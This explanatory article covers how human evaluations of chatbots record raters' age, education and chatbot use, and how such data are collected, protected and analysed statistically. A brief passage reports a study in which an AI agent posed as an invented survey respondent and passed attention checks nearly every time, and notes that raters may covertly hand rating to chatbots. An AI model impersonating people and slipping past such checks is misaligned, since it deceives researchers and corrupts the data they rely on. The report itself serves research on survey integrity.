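# Rater Demographics and Chatbot Experience in Human Evaluations of AI Systems

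## What are raters asked about themselves, and why?

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system produces. A person may score a summary from 1 to 7, chat with two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one, or try to tell whether their partner in a text conversation is a machine. Anyone who gives such a judgement is a rater, whether or not they also talked to the system. Researchers often ask raters about themselves too, including their age, their schooling, how well they know English and how often they use a chatbot. Each recorded fact is called a background variable. They ask because most judgements of quality can't be checked against a correct answer, so a score depends on the rater as well as the system, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

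Human judges are hard to avoid when evaluating chatbots. A computer can count how often a program succeeds in booking a restaurant table, but open-ended conversation has no such goal, and automatic measures that compare the words of a reply with those of a reference reply track human opinion only weakly. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) reviewed 105 papers from 2016 to 2020 in which people had rated chatbots, and found more than 27 criteria. Forty papers used overall quality. Many others used words such as "fluency", sometimes without a definition, and in nearly half of those cases the word meant grammar or naturalness. Raters given an undefined word have to decide what it means, which is one way their background could affect the scores.

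### Who judges, and in what way

Raters come from several pools, none of which is a cross-section of the people who use chatbots. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained its own "labelers". For *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh recruited 77 crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online platform for short paid tasks. Universities often use their own students. For *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave course credit to 109 students aged 19 to 31, 84 of them women. Most of the raters who judged marketing ideas for *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) worked in advertising or a related field.

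Raters also give their judgements in different forms. A Likert rating is a score on a short ordered scale. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers score each output of a language model from 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two outputs or systems is better. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, put two anonymous models side by side and let raters choose either one or a tie. A ranking combines many pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also had their labellers rank all the outputs for a prompt, and a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs.

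Raters' scoring habits affect scale ratings more than pairwise comparisons. Suppose one rater gives system A a 3 and system B a 4, while another gives them a 5 and a 6. Their average scores differ by two points, yet they agree that B is better by one point. In a pairwise comparison, both would have picked B. Such habits are common. Santhanam and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people avoided the ends of a scale and others did not. Pairwise comparison removes this problem but doesn't show whether either system is good. Santhanam and colleagues used a less common format, magnitude estimation, in which raters may write any number. About half of their raters saw a reference reply with a fixed value of 100 for comparison.

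Raters also differ in whether they took part in the conversation. Interactive raters judge their own conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an interrogator typed messages to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. External raters judge conversations they only read. Rathi and colleagues had each student read 50 of 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test. A reader cannot ask follow-up questions or notice how long a reply took. However, about ten students judged each transcript, and researchers need several judgements of the same text to measure inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters judge the same item the same way.

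Interactive raters' backgrounds can affect both what they ask and how they judge the answers. Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topic and required at least three turns of conversation, so two people of different ages may prefer different models for either reason. External raters who all read the same transcript differ only in how they judge it. Comparing the two kinds of rater is also difficult when they come from different populations, as Rathi and colleagues point out about their own study. Their readers were students, while the original interrogators had come through social media, so any gap between reading and interrogating is also a gap between those populations.

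### The questions themselves

Background questionnaires are usually short. Rathi and colleagues asked thirteen questions after the last transcript. Several were about the reader's strategy and feelings towards AI, and the rest were about birth year, gender, education, chatbot use and knowledge of language models. Santhanam and colleagues asked two questions about earlier studies before the task, then asked about age, gender, race and education at the end.

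Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, also ask raters about the subject of the recommendations. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, tested film-browsing screens on 578 crowdworkers and recorded how often each watched films. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, asked 300 people about each of ten genres, then asked how curious they were about recommended films.

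Some recent questionnaires cover chatbot use and language in more detail. Examples appear in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), on people who switch among four languages when they talk to AI; *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), on chatbots that agree too readily with their users; and *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), on AI help with new English slang. The table gives items from all of these, with original wording in quotation marks.

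| Variable | Item | Response options | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | "What is your highest Level of education?" | No formal qualifications; high school diploma; bachelor's degree; postgraduate degree; prefer not to say | Rathi and colleagues |
| Chatbot use | "How frequently do you interact with chatbots?" | Never; monthly; weekly; daily; prefer not to answer | Rathi and colleagues |
| Knowledge of language models | "How much do you know about Large Language Models, like GPT3?" | Never heard of them; somewhat familiar; have read a lot about them; conduct research with them; prefer not to say | Rathi and colleagues |
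| Experience as a rater | "Have you taken part in previous studies that involve evaluating conversational responses?" | Yes; no | Santhanam and colleagues |
| Experience of chatbots in studies | "Have you taken part in previous studies that involve talking to a chatbot?" | Yes; no | Santhanam and colleagues |
| Familiarity with AI | "How familiar are you with AI?" | 1 (not familiar at all) to 5 (very familiar) | *Beyond Bilingual* |
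| AI use | "How often do you (purposely) use AI?" | Daily; weekly; monthly; less than monthly; never | *Beyond Bilingual* |
| Recent chatbot use | Number of days in the past week with any use | Never; 1–3 days; 4–6 days; 7 days | *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* |
| Language fluency | Level of English in daily life | Six levels, from 0 (no proficiency) to 5 (native or bilingual) | *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* |
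| Film viewing | How often the person watches a film | Daily; more than once a week; less often but at least monthly; less than monthly | Schnabel and colleagues |
| Genre viewing | "How often do you watch [genre] movies?", for ten genres | 1 star (never) to 7 stars (very often) | Li and Tuzhilin |

Similar items can sort people differently. A student who tried a chatbot twice last year has no good answer to the frequency question of Rathi and colleagues, which has no option between "never" and "monthly", but would fit on the scale in *Beyond Bilingual*. The word "purposely" in the same item excludes AI that people encounter without seeking it, such as summaries above search results. At the other end, "daily" groups someone who asks one question a day with someone who uses a chatbot all afternoon. The questionnaire in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* separates the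 two with a further item on minutes per day.

The two questions from Santhanam and colleagues cover only participation in studies. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening at home, but has never done so for a researcher, should answer "no" to both. This mattered little in 2020, when few people had a chatbot worth talking to, but a "no" in their data is not equivalent to a "never" in later surveys. A full history of chatbot use would cover whether, how often and for what purpose someone uses chatbots, but few questionnaires cover all three. The codebook of *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of conversations with language models and people's feedback on them, comes closer than most, with separate entries for familiarity, direct use and frequency. The entry for direct use includes "unsure" as a third answer.

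Education has the same problem. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who use AI to fill in their answers, asked people for the highest level they have "completed or are currently attending", so a first-year doctoral student is counted at the doctorate level. Ouyang and colleagues asked for the highest level attained, which would put the same student one step lower.

Studies ask raters about characteristics that researchers suspect affect their ratings. Frequent chatbot users may hold a reply to a higher standard than newcomers would because they have seen many others. People who know how language models work may look for typical failures, such as invented facts. Those who have rated chatbots before may apply the standards of the last study. More years of education might make raters quicker to spot errors, or more tolerant of long and formal prose. Raters who read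 English with effort may miss a clumsy phrase that would bother a native speaker. Someone who watches horror films every week can tell an obvious horror recommendation from a good one. Age may affect what people want a chatbot for and what tone they expect from it. Gender and ethnicity may affect which remarks raters find offensive, because people differ in which insults have been aimed at them. Political views may influence how raters judge answers on disputed subjects.

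### What researchers do with the answers

Researchers most often use these questions to describe their sample. Schnabel and colleagues report that 42% of their crowdworkers watched a film more than once a week and another 15% did so daily, so most of the people who used the browsing screens choose films often. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about how they check a chatbot's claims, and list each person's gender, age, and whether they use AI weekly or daily. The table is small, but it shows that all eight were 29 or younger and already used AI regularly.

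Researchers also use the answers to decide who takes part or whose data to keep. Jones and Bergen dropped participants who said they had already been in a similar experiment, who made up 12 of 138 students and 11 of 169 workers from Prolific, another crowdwork platform. Santhanam and colleagues instead screened on platform records, admitting only crowdworkers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, an approval rate above 80 and more than 500 approved tasks. Both kinds of screening change the population under study. Requiring more than 500 approved tasks limits the panel to practised crowdworkers, and a study that admits only AI users, as the survey of 1,000 Americans by Warren and colleagues did, cannot show how non-users would have answered.

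Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many different groups, but they could not lawfully hire contractors by demographic criteria. So they asked applicants, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" and used the answers alongside three performance tests to select contractors. The question served as a stand-in for background, but it measures confidence as much as ability.

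A more ambitious use of these answers is to test whether judgements vary with the rater. For each answer in their exit survey, Jones and Bergen fitted a logistic regression, a model of how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with another quantity, to see whether it predicted if the interrogator correctly picked out the human. They did this separately for the students and the Prolific workers so that they could check a pattern in one group against the other. Differences between groups are easier to interpret in a Turing test, where verdicts are right or wrong, than in quality scores. Older raters might give every system half a point more, a leniency difference that leaves the ranking unchanged. They might prefer a different system, which is a rater-by-system interaction and can change the ranking. The gap could also be due to chance if a few unusual raters happened to be in the same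 age band.

Finally, background data allow a researcher to reweight the results. If a third of the raters but half of the target population are over 55, the researcher can give those raters' judgements more weight, so that each age group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and Petrova and colleagues did it with census figures for the United States and the United Kingdom.

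Li and Tuzhilin used the answers for another purpose, to build the experiment. They chose which fifteen films to show partly from the genre ratings, because their theory concerns how far a film is from what a person already knows, and randomly chosen films might all have been too close or too distant. In three further items, they asked how adventurous the person's viewing had been in the past month. They used those answers as a proxy for how much novelty the person had recently grown used to, which is a quantity in their theory.

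### From a list of labellers to a weighted sample

In early work at OpenAI, survey questions served only to describe the labellers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports the answers of 21 labellers to an optional, anonymous survey, and includes an assurance that the answers would not affect hiring or firing. The stated aim was transparency, on the argument that the people whose feedback shapes a model should include members of the groups it will affect, and that outsiders can check this only if they know who the labellers are.

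Two years later Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained on labellers' demonstrations and rankings. Nineteen labellers answered the survey, which covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not chatbot use or command of English. About three quarters were under 35. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest nationalities, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree, and nobody had a doctorate.

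The survey gave useful information about the people who had helped to form the model's behaviour, but it could not show whether their backgrounds had made any difference. Because it was anonymous, nobody could match a labeller's answers to that labeller's rankings. The sample was also too small. Only one of the 19 respondents (5.3%) was aged 55 to 64, so no analysis could separate the effect of age from the effect of that person's other characteristics.

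Petrova and colleagues used the same background variables to recruit raters, describe them, test for differences between groups and reweight the results. They collected judgements on 28 models from 23,404 people, recruited in 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, with at least 1,848 comparisons in each group. Each comparison is linked to the rater's background. Their statistical model estimates each chatbot's general level of skill, then adjusts it for each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation to capture preferences specific to one group. Finally, they apply census weights.

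Petrova and both coauthors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in the idea that evaluations need careful recruitment. That interest is no reason to distrust the design, which is far better suited to finding group differences than an anonymous survey of 19 people. However, they leave gender, education and socioeconomic status for later work, and their model has no term for how often a person uses chatbots.

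## When should the questions be asked, and can the answers be trusted?

Researchers can ask raters background questions before the task, after it, or split them between the two. Asking afterwards keeps the questions from influencing the ratings. Asking beforehand lets researchers screen raters and gives them background information on people who drop out. Either way, some raters will skip questions and others will answer inaccurately, so researchers comparing groups may not know for certain which group each rater belongs to.

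### Before or after the task

The main reason to ask demographic questions after the rating task is priming, in which an earlier question affects how a person approaches a later one. A rater who has just stated her ethnicity may have it in mind when she judges a chatbot's remark about race. If so, the questionnaire has helped produce the group difference that the researchers wanted to measure. This is most worrying when the material touches on identity. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe, nearly 22% of them on racial topics, and answered questions about themselves only after they had finished.

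Survey textbooks also recommend asking demographic questions last, for reasons that have little to do with priming. *Don't Save the Demographics for Last* (Schneider and Harknett, 2025) reviews the usual arguments: people find the questions dull, think them irrelevant to the survey's subject, or resent them as intrusive. If the questions offend someone at the end, researchers still have usable answers to the rest of the survey.

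The strongest argument for asking first is that researchers cannot fill a quota without knowing who belongs to which group. Aroyo and colleagues wanted about 120 American raters, spread equally over twelve groups (three age bands by four ethnic categories). They recruited 123 and later discarded 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 49 from the youngest band, Generation Z, although an equal split of all 123 would have put 41 there. Thirteen described themselves as multiracial, a category that was not in the plan. By the time these answers came in, every rater had judged all 350 conversations, so correcting the balance would have meant paying new people to do the whole task.

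For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people before having them talk to language models and rate the replies. They asked each person for six conversations, or 9,000 in total, and obtained 8,011. Because the survey came first, they have a profile even for participants who did fewer conversations than planned, and can check whether those people differ from the rest. The drawback is that before rating any replies, participants had already read a short primer on language models, written their own instructions for how an AI should behave, and scored the importance of qualities they would later rate, such as factuality. This order suited Kirk and colleagues, who wanted to compare what people say they value with what they reward in practice, but it would be a poor design for capturing first impressions.

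The task itself can also change some answers. An hour of rating doesn't change a rater's age, but it may change how familiar she feels with AI. Someone who has just watched a chatbot fail repeatedly may feel more or less expert than she did before. If raters saw different chatbots, their answers about familiarity can partly reflect which one they saw, and anyone who then divides raters by familiarity will mistake an effect of the experiment for a difference in background. Rathi and colleagues ran some risk of this by asking students about their knowledge of language models only after 50 transcripts.

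These two risks suggest splitting the questionnaire, with questions about chatbot experience before the task and questions about fixed facts, such as age and ethnicity, after it. Santhanam and colleagues used this order. Their early questions about past studies could still prime raters to see themselves as experienced judges, but they are less likely than a question about race to affect a judgement of offensive speech. Researchers can test whether the order matters by randomly assigning half the raters to answer the questions before the task and half after it. The difference between the two groups' ratings of the same outputs is an estimate of the priming effect.

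### What the placement experiments found

Schneider and Harknett tested the textbook advice on 1,475 employees of Starbucks, Rite Aid and Lowe's, recruited through Facebook advertisements. They randomly placed three questions, on ethnicity, age and gender, at the beginning, in the middle or near the end of an online survey about working conditions. Nearly half of the people who started had left by question 18 of 126, but drop-out did not differ significantly between the three versions.

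They then moved the three questions to the front of their regular survey and compared 31,581 people with 21,495 from the previous wave, who had seen the questions near the end. Again, they found no sign that asking early drove people away. Far fewer demographic answers were missing. Early placement also lowered the average recorded age and raised the share of people who reported being Hispanic, while the gender balance stayed the same. Younger and Hispanic workers had probably been more likely to leave before reaching the questions in their old position. Researchers who ask these questions last may therefore mistake the demographics of the people who stay for those of the whole sample.

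Older experiments had similar results. In *Impact of demographic survey questions on response rate and measurement* (2021), Ziegenfuss and colleagues posted one of three versions of a paper questionnaire to 4,448 people, with the demographic questions at the end, on a separate sheet, or left out. Response rates did not differ significantly between versions. Teclaw and colleagues (2012), whose work Schneider and Harknett review, randomised the question order in an online survey of employees at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. More people answered the demographic questions when they came first, and the average answers to the other questions were the same in both versions.

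That last result comes closest to a test of priming, but it does not settle whether priming affects AI evaluation. An overall average can stay the same while two groups' answers shift in opposite directions, which would distort a comparison between the groups. The employees were also answering questions about their work, and those answers may be less open to priming than a judgment about whether a joke about one's own ethnic group is acceptable. The experiments give good reason to stop worrying that early questions make people drop out. They offer much less evidence on whether early questions change ratings of sensitive material, so asking afterwards remains the cautious choice when the task is short enough for nearly everyone to finish.

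### Who leaves the questions blank

Most raters answer background questions at the end of a short task. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) gave crowdworkers several language tasks to build a dataset called POPQUORN. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness, which took a median of 13 minutes. Pei and Jurgens then explained why they were asking about the raters' backgrounds and let them decline to answer. Over 95% filled in the questionnaire.

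Professionals who volunteered their time were just as willing to answer. In *Creativity Benchmark*, the study of AI-written marketing ideas, 656 of 678 participants (97%) answered at least one of the optional questions. Some may have answered only one, but people who gave their gender as male, female or non-binary cast 10,859 of the 11,012 votes.

In a long study, questions left until the end miss the people who drop out. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, had people talk to three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. Of the 33 who started, 16 dropped out before they had tried all three versions, and the researchers excluded another four for incomplete surveys or a faulty set-up. They waited until after the study to ask the remaining 13 how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the ten who replied, four used one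 every day, four a few times a week, one a few times a month and one never.

Ten people are too few for any analysis to show much about chatbot experience, but the lack of information about those who dropped out is a more serious problem. People unused to chatbots might have found the coach tiresome and given up, or heavy users might have found it worse than the chatbots they already used. Either pattern would change how we should interpret the ratings of those who stayed, and the data cannot show which occurred. Before the study began, 106 people completed a questionnaire about exercise, stress and how empathetic they wanted a chatbot to be. Adding a question about chatbot use would have provided this information for everyone who later dropped out.

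Refusals cause a smaller version of the same problem. Leaving out people who decline to give their age shifts the result if they differ from those who answer. Treating "prefer not to say" as its own group seldom helps, because the group is usually tiny and its members may have nothing else in common. In *Creativity Benchmark*, this group cast fewer than 200 votes. People who do answer can also be left out. Pei and Jurgens removed 16 people from their analysis of offensiveness because they belonged to categories too rare to estimate.

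### Vague answers and outdated profiles

Even honest answers can measure experience poorly when a questionnaire asks how "familiar" raters are with AI, as many do, because people differ in how much experience they think the word requires. In the PRISM survey, which ran at the end of 2023, 89% of participants called themselves somewhat or very familiar with language models, but no more than 48% reported using one at least once a month. Some of the others may have read a lot about the technology, and some may have tried it only twice. A researcher who divided the sample by familiarity would put both in the same group as daily users.

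Frequency scales are better because they refer to something that happened, but they still depend on memory and on what the rater counts as use. Asking people how many days they used a chatbot in the past week, as some recent questionnaires do, gives them a period they can recall, although that week may not have been typical. A chatbot's usage history would be more accurate, but researchers would have to ask for much more private information to get it.

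Crowdwork platforms keep profiles of their workers, which researchers can use to recruit participants without a questionnaire, but profiles go out of date. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific's records to set up separate studies for 33 countries, and still found participants who had been born in or lived in other countries. They attributed this partly to outdated or incorrect profiles and kept those participants in the data. Pei and Jurgens received some background data from Prolific with their sample, but asked again so that people could consent to publication and describe themselves in their own terms. Other records have the same weakness. Ziegenfuss and colleagues found that people's stated ethnicity sometimes differed from administrative records, at similar rates wherever the questions appeared in the survey.

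### Answers that pay

A background question can also decide whether a person gets paid. If an advertisement asks for daily chatbot users, a worker who has never used one loses money by admitting it. Even a low rate of lying can fill a sample with impostors when the group is rare. Suppose that 2% of workers on a platform speak a certain language, and that 5% of the others would claim to speak it in order to qualify. Among 1,000 workers, 20 real speakers and 49 impostors would say yes, so more than two thirds of the sample would be impostors. If half the workers spoke the language, the same rate of lying would leave fewer than 5% impostors.

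Researchers can reduce the temptation to lie by hiding which answer qualifies. The coaching study, which paid $60, admitted only people who were inactive but willing to change. Its entry question offered five descriptions of exercise habits, and nothing in the wording showed which two qualified. A question such as "Do you use AI chatbots?" reveals the qualifying answer if the study's title mentions chatbots. Asking for the same fact again after the task removes the motive to lie, provided that researchers promise to pay participants even if their answers change.

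### A check by repetition

*DEUX* (Li, Hayati and colleagues, 2021) used a repeated question to find careless raters. The study compared five chatbots that recommend films, and 90 Mechanical Turk workers each talked to all five. Each worker answered "What kind of movies do you like?" by choosing from a list of genres before the first conversation, and answered it again after the last. If the two answers differed, the researchers discarded everything that worker had submitted. This excluded 32 of the 90 workers, so the published ratings come from the other 58.

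The first time they asked the questions, the researchers also wanted to prime workers to think about films, so that they would have something to say and would keep to the same tastes with every chatbot. If a worker had presented herself as a horror fan to one chatbot and a comedy lover to the next, she would have given the systems different problems, and her scores would not have been comparable.

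Excluding more than a third of the sample suggests either that many workers were careless or that the check was strict. Someone clicking at random will usually fail it, as intended. But a conscientious worker may also fail, either because they like nearly every genre and remember different ones the second time, or because five conversations about films reminded them that they like mysteries. People with broad tastes have more ways to give a different answer, so the check may have removed them more often than people devoted to a single genre. That would have distorted the background variable it was meant to protect. The check also easily passes a worker who invents a preference and remembers it. Reporting the chatbots' scores with and without the 32 excluded workers would show how much the scores depend on the rule.

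### When an AI fills in the survey

The repeated question is meant to catch respondents who are too careless to be consistent, but an AI agent is consistent without extra effort. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an agent that answers questionnaires as an invented person. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials and kept its answers consistent with that person's age, education and other traits. Such an agent would give the same favourite genre before and after the task.

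Many cases will fall short of full automation. A person may answer the background questions herself and paste the rest into a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* examines this kind of behaviour. At the start of the PRISM survey, Kirk and colleagues asked people not to submit text written by a language model. Such a request may influence people who had not thought about the matter, but it won't stop someone who is doing many surveys at once.

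Raters who let a chatbot do their rating are a particular problem for studies of chatbot experience, because daily chatbot users are probably the most likely to do this. Suppose that daily users give higher scores to long, orderly answers. They may have developed a taste for such answers, or some of them may have used a model that scores such answers higher. Their reported chatbot use would be accurate in both cases, but the conclusion about human taste would be wrong in the second. Supervised sessions, or raters whom the researchers know personally, protect against this better than another attention check, but they make the sample smaller and less varied.

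### The privacy of raters

Other researchers can test for group differences only if they can link each rating to the person who gave it, but that link puts raters' privacy at risk. In the DICES data, every row includes a code for the rater along with their gender, ethnicity and age band. Two genders, five ethnic categories and three age bands make 30 combinations for 104 people, an average of three or four raters in each. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could narrow the search to a few raters, whose data would include that colleague's opinions on hundreds of conversations about race, politics and gender.

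Small studies can expose participants even without releasing a data file. Li and colleagues printed a table listing the age, gender, step count and stress level of each of their 13 coaching participants. Seven of the 13 are the only person of their age and gender in the table, and a second table gives most participants' attitudes to AI under the same codes. The researchers did some of their recruiting by emailing computer science students at their own university, where people might well know who had signed up.

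The PRISM profiles go much further and can include religion, marital status, employment, country of birth and a short description of the person's values. A code links each profile to conversations on subjects the participant chose as important or controversial. Kirk and colleagues asked people not to give names, addresses or emails in the description, and grouped the free-text answers on ethnicity and religion into broader categories for analysis. Grouping makes people harder to recognise but also makes the data less useful. For example, replacing birth years with ten-year bands can hide any difference between people aged 25 and 34.

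Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs. Organisations may process these data only on certain grounds, which include explicit consent and scientific research under legal safeguards. Age, education and chatbot use are not on the list, but the ordinary rules on personal data still apply to them. The regulation also applies to a dataset in which codes replace names, as long as someone can still link the codes to people.

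Raters need to consent to demographic questions before they start the task, even if the questions come at the end. A rater who learns only on the last page that payment depends on stating her politics has much less freedom to refuse. Aroyo and colleagues had all their raters sign a form consenting to the collection of detailed demographics, asked the questions after the task, and included "Prefer not to answer" as an option for each one. Kirk and colleagues also obtained consent at the outset and let raters decline any demographic question.

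### What researchers should report

For a long time most researchers reported little about the people who labelled their data. Pei and Jurgens cite a review by Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) of 63 datasets on offensive language, only 12 of which came with detailed information about the annotators. Several groups have drawn up forms for reporting this information. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) asked researchers to describe annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. Shimorina and Belz (2022) designed *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* for studies in which people judge a system's output. It has entries for the number of raters, their expertise and pay, whether they already knew the research team, and how they were recruited and trained. CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues (2022), is a framework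 for documenting the main decisions at each stage of a crowdsourced annotation project.

Researchers fill in these forms in ordinary prose, which a search engine or a program cannot easily use. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) proposed Croissant-RAI, a set of labelled fields that accompanies a dataset. One field holds the annotators' demographics, another the number of human labels per item, and another any analysis of systematic disagreement between demographic groups. Their worked example is DICES, whose demographic field gives counts of the 104 raters by gender, age band and ethnic group. This field is still free text, so a program can find the description but cannot readily compare it with another dataset's. No field is reserved for when raters answered the questions or how many declined, though a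 careful researcher could put both in the description of the annotation procedure.

In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made this kind of documentation compulsory for one of its tracks. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submitted to the track must include a minimal set of Croissant-RAI fields, and that reviewers would see a flag on submissions without them. The online form, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, has fields for the language background and location of the people who did the work and, for crowdworkers, the platform, screening criteria and pay. Researchers are also asked to declare any sensitive information in the data, including political and religious beliefs, give the legal and ethical basis for holding it, and describe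 the privacy risk that remains after measures such as removing names.

The form has no question about how often raters use chatbots. The requirement also applies only to datasets submitted to that track, so it does not cover a paper that reports average human ratings without releasing them as a dataset.

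## How can one test whether ratings depend on the rater?

Comparing two rater groups' scores for the same chatbot can mislead a researcher about whether the choice of raters matters. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical groups that score two chatbots from 1 to 5. One group gives bot X an average of 3.0 and bot Y an average of 3.5, while the other gives them 4.0 and 4.5. The second group is more lenient and scores each bot a full point higher, but both groups put Y half a point ahead. A company choosing between the bots would make the same choice whichever group it had hired.

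If the second group's scores were swapped, so that it gave X 4.5 and Y 4.0, it would still be a point more lenient on average, but it would prefer X to Y. This is a rater-by-system interaction. Its size is the second group's gap between the bots (Y minus X) minus the first group's, which is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0. In the original example both gaps are +0.5, so the interaction is zero.

An interaction can appear even when groups agree about which system is better. A group that uses more of the scale might give two bots 2 and 4, while a more cautious group gives them 2.5 and 3.5. The gap between the bots differs by one point, which is an interaction, but both groups prefer the same bot. The top of the scale can also hide a preference, because a lenient group that gives one system nearly full marks has little room to rate another higher. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021),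 crowdworkers scored summaries for repetition from 1 to 7, and most of the judgements were 7, meaning no repetition.

Differences in leniency between groups of raters are harmless only if every group rates every system. If students rated last year's chatbot and crowdworkers rated this year's, a difference in leniency would look like a change in chatbot quality.

Finch and colleagues compared groups by the gaps between their ratings of different bots. For each pair of bots, they expressed the gap in standard deviations, took the absolute difference between two groups' gaps, and averaged these differences over all pairs. A small average means that the groups see similar differences between the bots. But absolute differences cannot cancel out, so chance alone will push the average above zero, especially when a group is small, and one of their four groups had three members.

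### One model with a term for each difference

A multilevel model can estimate leniency and interaction together. It is a regression that allows for several ratings coming from the same rater or concerning the same item, and it treats each rating as a sum:

> rating = baseline + system + group + group-by-system + rater + rater-by-system + item + residual

The table explains each term and gives its value in the two versions of the example.

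| Term | Meaning | Second group gives 4.0 and 4.5 | Second group gives 4.5 and 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The first group's average for bot X | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| System | How much higher the first group rates Y than X | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Group | How much higher the second group rates X than the first group does | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Group-by-system | How far the second group's gap between Y and X departs from the first group's | 0 | −1.0 |
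| Rater | One person's harshness or generosity, compared with their group | Varies by person | Varies by person |
| Rater-by-system | One person's preference between the bots, compared with their group | Varies by person | Varies by person |
| Item | How well a particular question or conversation scores with everyone | Varies by item | Varies by item |
| Residual | Whatever is left, such as a lapse of attention | Varies by rating | Varies by rating |

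The first four terms are fixed effects, which means that the model estimates a single value for each. The terms for raters and items are random effects. For raters, the model assumes that the baselines follow a bell curve around the group's average and estimates how wide the curve is, rather than estimating 100 unrelated baselines for 100 raters. This assumption makes it possible to compare groups. Each rater belongs to only one group, so unrestricted baselines could account for any gap between groups.

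As Steen and Markert explain, the rater term (a random intercept) lets raters differ in how harsh they are, and the rater-by-system term (a random slope) lets them differ in which system they prefer. The item term matters most when groups rate different items, because without it a group that happened to get the hard questions would look harsh.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted models of this kind to 101,286 safety judgements that 252 raters made about 1,340 conversations. All the conversations were with one chatbot, so the models have no system terms. One version predicts each judgement from the rater's ethnicity, gender, age and education and from the phase of data collection, with a random intercept for each rater and each conversation. Raters could answer "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe", and the steps between these answers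 may not be equal. The researchers therefore used an ordinal model, which assumes a hidden continuous scale of concern and estimates the points at which raters switch from one answer to the next.

Pairwise comparisons need no term for leniency, so the group adjustments that Petrova and colleagues estimate for each chatbot are all interactions.

### Counting ratings as if they were people

Leaving out the rater term is a common mistake, and it can make a chance difference look like overwhelming evidence that two groups differ. Suppose there are two groups of ten raters, and every rater scores the same 50 replies, giving 500 ratings per group. Raters' personal baselines vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and each rater's scores vary around that baseline with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the second group's average is 0.3 points higher, the groups may really differ, or the second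 may happen to include a few generous raters.

A researcher who treats all 1,000 ratings as independent combines the two kinds of variation into a total standard deviation of 1.0 (since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1). This gives the gap a standard error of √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The standard error is roughly how much the gap would vary if someone repeated the study with new raters. The gap is 4.7 times this standard error, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the ratio is above about 2, so the evidence looks very strong.

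But the study has only 20 people. The average of ten personal baselines has a variance of 0.6²/10 = 0.036, however many replies each person scores. The 500 residuals add only 0.8²/500, or about 0.001. Summing the variances for both groups and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.27, so the ratio of the gap to its standard error falls to 1.1. Chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

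The first calculation is wrong because 50 scores from one person resemble each other, so each adds less information than a score from someone new. In this example, stable differences between raters account for 36% of the variance. Ignoring them understates the variance of each group's average by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.36, or about 19. A group's 500 ratings therefore carry about as much information as single ratings from 27 people. Collecting more ratings from the same raters hardly helps. With 500 replies each instead of 50, the standard error would fall only from 0.273 to 0.269.

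A single rater can also produce the whole gap between two groups. If one rater in a group of ten scores everything three points lower than she otherwise would, the group's average drops by 0.3. A plot with one dot per rater shows whether the groups differ throughout or one of them contains an outlier. Researchers can also rerun the analysis, leaving out one rater at a time, to see whether the result depends on any one person.

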